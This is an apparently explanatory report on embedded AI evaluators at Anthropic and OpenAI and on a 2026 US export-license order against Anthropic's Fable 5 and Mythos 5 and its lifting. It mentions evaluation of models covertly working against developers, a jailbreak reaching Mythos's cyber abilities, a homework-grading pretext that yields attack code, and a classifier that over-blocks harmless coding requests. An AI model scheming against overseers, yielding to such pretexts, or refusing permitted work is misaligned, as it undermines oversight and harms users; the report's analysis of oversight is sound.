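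### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators have recently moved from testing finished models to working in developers' offices. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, gives the main reason in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage while only the company's own staff are using it, and some risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

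In these arrangements, the developer gives outsiders access and lets them write what they think, but reserves the right to remove passages, ask for a delay or refuse a request for documents.

METR had worked under milder versions of this arrangement. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a copy of an Anthropic report with five passages that the public version lacked, and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then gave METR more direct access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR (2026) explained that the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in that report but had no editorial control over it.

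### Anthropic's terms for METR

In October 2026 six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments under the arrangement described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto them (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

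Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners have a legal right to be there, and their agency can order a bank to change its practices, though their reports are confidential. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can't order anything, so nearly all its influence comes from what it publishes.

The redactions therefore matter, and in practice they have not been very narrow. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so a right this broad can let the company redact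 nearly everything the evaluator gains from special access.

According to METR, Anthropic said the missing material was confidential and might help rival developers move faster. This is a plausible safety reason, but it also matches the company's commercial interest, and an outsider can't tell which of the two explains a particular gap.

The public still learned a fair amount. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction right, and say whether a finding depended significantly on missing evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what was withheld, which they would not know from a system card. But METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts might have reached different conclusions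 if they had been able to examine it.

A separate problem is that the company being evaluated may pay the evaluator. In September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reported that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it and conceded that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's own criteria for independence rule out evaluators that hold its shares or depend on it financially. Accenture has annual revenue of around $70 billion and can survive the loss of one client, but the managers of the unit doing this work may worry more about losing Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) noted that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they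 should report it.

### OpenAI's terms for its four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". On November 16 the company named four of them in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The four have quite different jobs:

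| Assessor | What it examines | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice; six staff for four months | Two reports, including questions it could not assess |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), with priorities that METR sets within that run | Its findings, subject to OpenAI's general terms |
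| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Lessons from the work, written up as it progresses |

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work, which seems right. The work may make OpenAI's models safer without telling the public much.

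Apollo's terms are the most detailed on how evaluators can use what employees tell them. If an engineer told an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo couldn't publish this unless it established the fact independently or OpenAI formally attested to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz quoted these terms, along with a rule that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. The rule is welcome but hard to enforce, since embarrassing facts about a company's internal systems are usually also confidential.

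OpenAI also influences which employees Apollo hears from. If someone not on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule may deter an engineer with a serious complaint from contacting them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

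Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for further access. Transluce will report publicly which requests it made and which OpenAI refused. It wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

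The most serious restriction on Transluce concerns models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will examine at least one of these models but cannot publish any results about it. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, the public will hear nothing from Transluce about the models most likely to pose those risks. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company should at least read them.

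A developer's request to delay publication can be legitimate. Security researchers routinely give a company time to repair a flaw before they describe it in public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in its principles for assessors, also asks for time to fix the problems they find before they publish. But developers now release models every few months, so a report published a month late may describe a model that customers have already replaced.

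Mowshowitz concluded that the program falls short of Altman's promise, but he found it plausible that the program satisfies the White House accord, as OpenAI claims. The accord sets no minimum level of access, so even Transluce's six-week pilot might qualify.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about a redaction or a request for access, the dispute goes first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the board committee, so no one outside OpenAI decides it. An evaluator could in theory sue for breach of contract, but it would need the same company's permission for its next assessment. Transluce and OpenAI plan to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not yet settled its terms.

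## The June 2026 export license order against Anthropic

The US government helped test Claude Fable 5 before Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had also approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

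### From release to shutdown

In April Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, but judged it too good at finding software flaws for general release. Fable 5 had similar abilities with strict safeguards around cybersecurity and biology, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, a version without those safeguards, only to a small number of trusted organizations. Several sources said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) that officials had told the company they would treat the release as the first test case for President Trump's June 2 executive order on voluntary testing.

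On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that they said gave access to some of Mythos's abilities. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

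The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving details. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models Looks Increasingly Shaky* linked the 90-minute deadline to the written order. In the Axios timeline, the deadline came from the phone call and expired almost three hours before the order arrived.

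The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to help. An official told Fox Business that the company had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat, and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and the company had never refused to fix anything. Both sides may be describing the same calls accurately if Anthropic declined to withdraw the model but asked what was wrong with it. Nobody has published a record of the calls.

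Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

### Why a bar on foreigners shut out Americans

Lutnick's letter, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), said that "until further notice" Anthropic needed a license to export either model anywhere or to provide it to any "foreign person". The export rules define the term to include anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, wherever that person is. It therefore covers a Canadian nurse working in Ohio on a temporary visa, but not an Irish citizen with a green card.

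Anthropic could not reliably tell these two people apart. A billing address or an internet connection may show roughly where customers are, but not their nationality. A business customer may have employees of thirty nationalities sharing one account, and other companies build Anthropic's models into their own products. The company had good reason not to guess, because Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any failure to comply.

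The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government. The British institute that had helped test Fable's safeguards would have needed an American license to use the model again. Keir Starmer, then the British Prime Minister, asked Trump for an exemption, but Trump refused.

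### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, gave the administration's account on X on June 13. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities, and that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He said the government had then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Sacks added that Anthropic itself had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation (New Kerala, 2026). He found it hard to see how a jailbreak that gave access to such a weapon could not be serious.

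Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) distinguished between universal jailbreaks, which unlock many forbidden abilities, and narrow ones, which work only in certain cases. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said that every developer's safeguards were vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass.

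Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on June 14 asking the government to end the restrictions.

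Anthropic's comparison with other models covered only the easy flaws found in the demonstration. It does not rule out a larger danger, because the same method might find more serious flaws in a harder target. But if officials had evidence of such a danger, they apparently did not share it with Anthropic, even though they wanted the company to fix the problem.

In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?*, Hoefer (2026) described two possible tests behind this dispute. A government can ask whether a model adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, or it can restrict any model that has a sensitive ability, however common that ability is. Anthropic's defense works only under the first test. Hoefer took the second seriously because nobody can withdraw an ability once it has spread, and waiting for proof may mean acting too late. An official told Axios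 that other models did not threaten national security because they did not reach Mythos's level. This suggests that the government was also comparing models, and that the two sides mostly disagreed about the facts.

The government's reasons were also hard to reconcile. Sacks said the restriction could end when Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. But according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official had said on June 12 that the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic could meet the first condition but had no control over the second. Neither condition explains well why the order covered Mythos 5, which only selected organizations could use and which never had Fable's strict safeguards.

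In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. He did not mention cybersecurity or the jailbreak. A report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos would fit his stated reason better, but Hoefer noted that the report rested on a single source and that Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with the company.

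Some observers suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out. Earlier that year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. This doesn't prove that the order was retaliation, but the government issued it in a private letter and published no evidence, which did little to dispel the suspicion.

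### How an is-informed letter works

BIS normally restricts a product by adding it to a public list or by publishing a rule about certain buyers and uses. It can act faster by sending an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a named export. Under the rule on military intelligence that Lutnick cited, the process works as follows:

1. BIS decides that certain exports carry an "unacceptable risk" of reaching a military intelligence service in one of the countries the rule covers, or of serving such a service's purposes.
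2. It notifies the company individually. BIS does not have to publish the letter or invite comments, and the license requirement takes effect immediately.
3. The company can apply for a license through BIS's online system. It must include everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption that it will refuse.
4. The requirement lasts until BIS changes or withdraws it. A company that exports without a license in the meantime risks civil and criminal penalties.

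The presumption of refusal in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* makes the license requirement close to a ban. The license application also suits a company that knows its buyers. A chip maker can describe the laboratory that ordered a thousand processors, but Anthropic had released Fable to hundreds of millions of people and was already trying to keep foreign adversaries out.

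In 2022 BIS used is-informed letters to tell Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its most advanced AI chips to China and Russia. It published a general rule on chips for China that October. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that letters about chips have often preceded public restrictions. Those letters concerned physical goods and particular destinations or buyers, and Just Security called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

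The government did not publish the letter, but Reuters had seen a copy by June 15, and Bloomberg published the text on June 16. Until then, most outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's description. Rozenshtein, writing on the morning of June 15, could only say which law the government was "most likely" using.

### The two authorities

Lutnick relied on one statute and one regulation. The statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, requires the Commerce Secretary to control exports of certain emerging technologies. It expressly allows interim controls, which the Secretary can impose by "informing a person" that it needs a license. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

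This wording appears to fit an is-informed letter well, but the power covers only technology that the government has identified under subsection (a) of the same section, which FindLaw reproduces. That subsection requires a process with several departments and a public comment period. The government must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether they would stop it from spreading.

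No public record shows that the government put Fable or Mythos through this process in the three days after their release. The government's lawyers could argue that interim controls exist because the full process is slow, and could point out that Commerce asked for public comment in 2018 on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI. Neither argument quite fits the text, which applies interim controls to technology already identified, and asking for comments on a broad field is not the same as identifying two models.

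Section 4817 also bars the Secretary from using this power over anything described in 50 U.S.C. 1702(b), which protects, among other things, "informational materials" such as books and films. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats that protection as a feature of sanctions law that the export regulations lack, which is true of the regulations in general but not of the power that Lutnick used. Whether a model or its answers count as informational materials is an open question, and a customer raised it in a lawsuit filed on June 23.

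The regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, avoids the problem of identification because it applies to "any item subject to" the export rules. But it addresses a particular danger, the military intelligence services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea. Russia's GRU is one of the services listed.

Both authorities apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers of items the export rules cover. The government therefore had to show that a hosted model is a covered item and that using the model over the internet counts as transferring it.

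### Whether a hosted model is a controlled item

American export rules cover physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Rozenshtein considered a model's weights the clearest fit, because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration added the weights of some advanced models to the control list in January 2025, but Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Weights can be subject to the export rules without being on the list, so the government could still argue that the rules cover them.

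A control on model weights alone would have had very little effect, because the weights stay on the servers where the model runs and ordinary users never receive them. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees who work with the weights directly.

Lutnick's letter named the models, not their weights. If the models themselves are the controlled item, this was the first time Commerce had taken that position, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm also noted that the letter identified no other item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use. The regulatory definition of technology does include the word "models", but it has since at least 1996, long before companies sold access to chatbots.

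Harvard Law Review suggested that Anthropic might escape the order because the rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Fable's users could use the software but not obtain it. Opponents of the order who argue that users never receive the model would also struggle to claim that Anthropic has already published it. Mythos 5 would not qualify anyway, because only a small group could use it.

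### Whether using a model is an export

When someone in Paris uses Fable, a prompt travels to a server and an answer comes back, but the model does not move. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) described what crosses the border as access to a capability, not possession of a technology.

For users inside the United States, the government needed the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as exporting it to that person's country. Letting a Brazilian engineer in San Francisco copy Anthropic's source code could be a deemed export to Brazil. It is much less obvious that letting the same engineer ask Fable to summarize a contract releases anything about how Fable works.

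The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) advice on cloud computing favors Anthropic. BIS (2009) advised that renting out computing power over the internet is a service outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The provider also had no general duty to ask about a customer's nationality, which may help explain why a technology company would not know its customers' nationalities 17 years later. In 2011 BIS advised that letting a foreign national maintain a cloud provider's servers was not a deemed export of the customers' content, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to people who use software online without downloading it.

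These opinions remain on the BIS website, and companies have relied on them widely, but they address particular services. The 2009 opinion concerned customers who ran their own programs on someone else's computers, whereas Fable writes the answers itself. The 2014 opinion found no export of software but added that "there may be export of technology in this context".

That remark does not rule out what is probably the government's best argument. Rozenshtein suggested that some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology, because they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for a cyberattack. These answers plainly reach the user. The government could add that nobody can predict which conversation will produce such an answer, so it had to stop all foreign access until it trusted the safeguards.

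This argument would justify a broad ban only if the safeguards were failing, which Anthropic denied. It also fits the letter poorly, because Lutnick restricted the models and named no category of answers. BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone is not a release, which makes it harder to restrict answers that a model has not yet given.

The government might instead argue that giving access to a model amounts to giving it away, because a rival can ask the model a very large number of questions and use the answers to train its own. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do it. But Harvard Law Review compared distillation to working backward from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, to the source code that people wrote. Skilled engineers can sometimes do this, but the deemed export rule still leaves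 out object code. It is therefore hard to see why the possibility of similarly laborious copying should make access to a chatbot count as giving away the model.

Congress was already considering a bill, the *Remote Access Security Act*, that would settle much of this question. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and it was still pending in late June. The bill would let BIS regulate "remote access" as a category separate from exports. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, from a different location than the item, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

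The bill's supporters mainly wanted to stop foreign adversaries from renting advanced chips they could not buy. But BIS would hardly need the new power if it could already treat remote use as an export, so the bill helps Anthropic's case. This evidence is not conclusive, because one chamber's vote in 2026 does not change the meaning of a 2018 law, and legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm a power an agency may already have.

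Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted" that it might not restrict chatbot access, according to Gizmodo. If he is right, Anthropic could lawfully have left Fable online. But it would have risked its business, and perhaps its executives' liberty, on a reading that the official who signed the letter clearly did not share. A criminal case would also have been difficult to explain to investors in the company's planned share offering.

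### Whether a rule about military intelligence can cover the world

The government had a plausible reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported offensive abilities gave this concern a factual basis. A ban that applied only to people in China and Russia would be easy to get around, because an officer of a hostile service can open an account under a false name from almost anywhere. The regulation covers the named countries' services "wherever located".

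The regulation lets BIS require a license for "specific exports", but Lutnick restricted every export to every foreign person. Almost any useful product could reach a hostile service through a third country. If that possibility were enough to require a license, a rule about a short list of military bodies would give BIS general power over American trade. Mayer Brown called a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

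The statute names no countries, so it seems a better basis for a worldwide order. But it requires the Secretary, when deciding how strict a control should be, to consider which countries face restrictions and who will probably use the technology. He could consider both and still choose a worldwide control, but the letter did not explain why Canada needed the same treatment as Russia.

The statute could support a worldwide control, but it depends on an identification process that the government apparently did not complete. The regulation requires no such process but is limited to particular military users. Citing both does not obviously solve either problem, because a court could still ask which one authorizes the whole order.

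### Questions from Congress and Kessler's evidence

On June 18, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions. In the letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process, and what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities and whether the government had tested them against the same standard. Other questions covered how much warning Anthropic had received, what it had to do to get the restriction lifted, and who would decide.

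A company whose license application is refused would normally get written answers to some of these questions. The four members of Congress asked for a reply by June 26 and offered to hold a classified discussion if necessary, but their letter does not compel the department to answer.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications but do not have to approve an is-informed letter.

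Kessler appears to be right about the military-intelligence regulation, since its text does not require BIS to consult anyone before informing a company. But his answer weakens the government's position under the statute, because the power to impose interim controls depends on a process that must involve other departments. The government could reply that the identification happened earlier and separately, but it would then have to say when.

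Kessler also denied that the order was "based on a phone call". He said BIS had acted on an evaluation of the risks, and that such assessments happen at CAISI, the department's testing body. The timing makes this answer hard to assess. If tests before June 9 had already revealed the danger, it is strange that officials let the release go ahead. If officials learned of the danger only from Amazon's report, the government evaluated it in about a day. That is possible for a narrow technical claim, but it leaves little time to consider whether the ban should include every foreigner.

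Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of through rules that apply to everyone. Another Democrat, Ami Bera, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward under the voluntary executive order. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's procedure.

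With that remark, Kessler extended the threat from Anthropic to the whole industry. A developer can decline a voluntary test, but it now has to consider that a license requirement might follow. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could publish a control in a temporary category for new technologies, so that developers would at least know what technical threshold concerned the government. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of advanced models, but he told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

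## How the order was lifted: commitments and a reserved right

Anthropic and the Commerce Department settled their dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in private talks, and Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the results in two letters. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while chief executive Dario Amodei stayed largely out of the talks. People familiar with the talks said that Amodei's absence helped reduce friction and that officials had promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic addressed the government's security concerns (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Neither side published a list of those concerns.

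### June 26: a list of trusted partners

On June 26, two weeks after the order, Lutnick wrote to Brown that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide the model to the organizations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). About 200 firms had been using Mythos earlier that month, so many were still waiting for access. The government had its own reason to hurry, because the shutdown had also affected the National Security Agency, as Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported.

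The annex was not public. Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that it was unclear which companies would get access.

Legally, Lutnick was only relaxing an export rule. His June 12 order had not prohibited Americans from using Mythos 5, so an unlisted company could still have used it lawfully by keeping it from every foreign employee. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check this, and it restored access only to the approved organizations. In practice, Americans could use the model only through an organization on the list of export exemptions.

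Lutnick also kept broad freedom to change the terms. If circumstances changed, he could "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements on the Covered Models", apparently meaning both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. He could alter the list of approved organizations "at any time", whether or not circumstances had changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. A water company on the list could therefore lose the model overnight even if neither it nor Anthropic had done anything wrong. His other requirements would "remain in effect until further notice", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026), and Fable 5 stayed offline.

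Lutnick gave Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" as one of his reasons for easing the order, but did not elaborate. Four days later, he added that he would tighten the order again if Anthropic broke that commitment, a condition missing from the passages reporters had quoted earlier.

### June 30: three commitments in the letter, four in public

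On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls completely, so Anthropic no longer needed a license under them for either model. The letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future models, and to report malicious activity.

Anthropic published its own four-item list the same day in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), describing the items as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. The two lists partly overlap.

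| Subject | Lutnick's letter | Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Security risks | Detect and address them proactively | Investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, and share new safeguards so that officials can test them |
| New models | Work on protocols and standards for current and future models | Give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, with staff to help; work toward a voluntary industry standard |
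| Malicious activity | Report it to the government | Notify officials of significant jailbreaks and misuse, share threat reports before publishing them, and join a federal clearinghouse for software flaws |
| Research | No equivalent | Set up teams to work on government priorities and provide a "significant" amount of computing power |

Lutnick's version is broader in several places. "Security risks" could include a thief copying the model's weights or an employee selling access to it, while Anthropic wrote mainly about jailbreaks and misuse. His second commitment covers future models in general, while Anthropic promised early access only to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, which might exclude a smaller, cheaper model. Anthropic also promised to report only "significant" problems. Lutnick's commitment on malicious activity has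 no such limit in the published accounts, but one must exist in practice, because people try to use popular chatbots for petty fraud every day and the government can't want a report on each attempt.

Anthropic's list goes further on research. Computing power is expensive, and the company offered the government a share of it without giving an amount.

Outsiders do not know how long officials will have a model before its release, how quickly Anthropic must report misuse, or whether it may release a model over the evaluators' objections. When Lutnick reserved the right to act again, he used the phrase "its commitments", and it is unclear whether that means only his three or also Anthropic's four. If Anthropic halved the government's computing power, for example, it would break a public promise, but perhaps not one it had made to Lutnick.

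Anthropic's most concrete change, which is on neither list, was to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to Fable 5 and blocks risky ones. According to Anthropic, the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. That figure covers only one technique, so it shows little about how Fable would handle others. Anthropic also said that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards Fable had when Lutnick restricted it.

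The published commitments do not require Anthropic to keep the classifier at its present strength. The classifier also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests, and Anthropic has said it will refine the classifier to reduce these mistakes. If the block rate then fell to 95 percent, Commerce could say that Anthropic was failing to address a security risk, and Anthropic could call the change routine maintenance.

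Lutnick also lifted the export restrictions on Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards by design, and the classifier does not explain that decision. He attributed the order's withdrawal to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Semafor had reported that officials worried about a Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Stricter vetting of partners would address that worry, but neither side has said whether Anthropic agreed to it. It was "not immediately clear" what had persuaded officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

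### Two grounds for reconsidering

In the last paragraph of the June 30 letter, Commerce reserved a right that extends to "the necessity of reimposing a license requirement". Either changed circumstances or a broken commitment is enough for Commerce to use it, so Anthropic could face the restriction again even if it keeps every commitment.

The Spencer Fane commentary is the fullest published analysis of this clause. Its writers, Diana Shutzer and Nicholas Solosky, were not neutral, since they also represented Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued over the June 12 order. Their account of the two grounds is still reliable because Reuters also saw the letter and described the same grounds, as Sobhan reported.

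Even with this clause, Commerce would need a legal basis for another is-informed letter. If Anthropic reported a gang of romance scammers two weeks late, it would arguably have broken a commitment. But the regulation that Lutnick cited in June addresses the danger of foreign military intelligence, which has nothing to do with romance scammers, so Commerce would have to find another justification. The clause still serves as a warning and makes it harder for Anthropic to argue later that it had relied on a final settlement.

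Commerce decides for itself whether circumstances have changed, and Lutnick did not say which circumstances count. A more powerful jailbreak presumably would, but so might a leak at a partner company or a crisis over Taiwan. Anthropic has little control over most of these events, so it cannot protect itself simply by behaving well. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Commerce relies on CAISI to assess risks. But Shutzer and Solosky found no defined criteria for bringing the requirement back, and nobody has reported that Commerce must obtain a CAISI finding or show it to Anthropic.

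Commerce, which received Anthropic's commitments, also decides whether Anthropic has broken one. Much of the evidence would have to come from Anthropic, which can see how people use its models. Commercial contracts often give a party that breaks a term a set period to correct the breach, and allow termination only if the breach is serious. Neither protection appears in the published accounts of Lutnick's letter, so a single late report could be enough for Commerce to use its reserved right.

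On either ground, the letter does not guarantee Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal. Even if BIS's ordinary appeals procedure covered such a letter, Kessler would be reviewing a decision by Lutnick, his superior.

The two grounds also conflict. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about malicious activity, but an honest report could be evidence that circumstances have changed, and staying silent would break the commitment. American aviation regulators deal with a similar problem by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. Anthropic has no comparable assurance, so it has a reason to interpret "significant" narrowly when it decides what to report.

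Leaving the clause vague can be defended, because nobody can list in advance every way an AI model might become dangerous, and an official who can reverse a decision may be more willing to make it. Lutnick might have kept Fable offline longer if lifting the order had meant giving up the power to restore it. But he could have kept nearly all of that flexibility while promising to state in writing what had changed.

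### A safeguard flaw in a later model

To see how much the procedure matters, suppose Anthropic releases a new model in 2027. A month later, a university researcher finds that the model will write working attack code if the user pretends to be grading a student's homework. Anthropic reproduces the result that evening and expects to have a fix in ten days.

Under the June 30 letter, events might unfold like this:

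1. Anthropic tells the government about the flaw, as it promised.
2. Commerce decides what to do. It can wait for the fix, telephone Anthropic and ask it to withdraw the model, or send a new is-informed letter. The June 30 letter withdrew controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Commerce could not "reimpose" a requirement on a model that never had one. It would need a fresh finding of risk. But one of the commitments covers future models, so if Anthropic handled the flaw badly, Commerce might restrict Fable 5 again too.
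3. A new license requirement takes effect immediately. Unless Anthropic has found a way to check its users' nationality, it probably has to shut the model off for everyone.
4. The two sides negotiate without a timetable. In June, partial relief took 14 days and full relief took 18. Even if Anthropic finishes its fix on the tenth day, Commerce has no deadline for testing it.
5. Customers find out when the model stops working.

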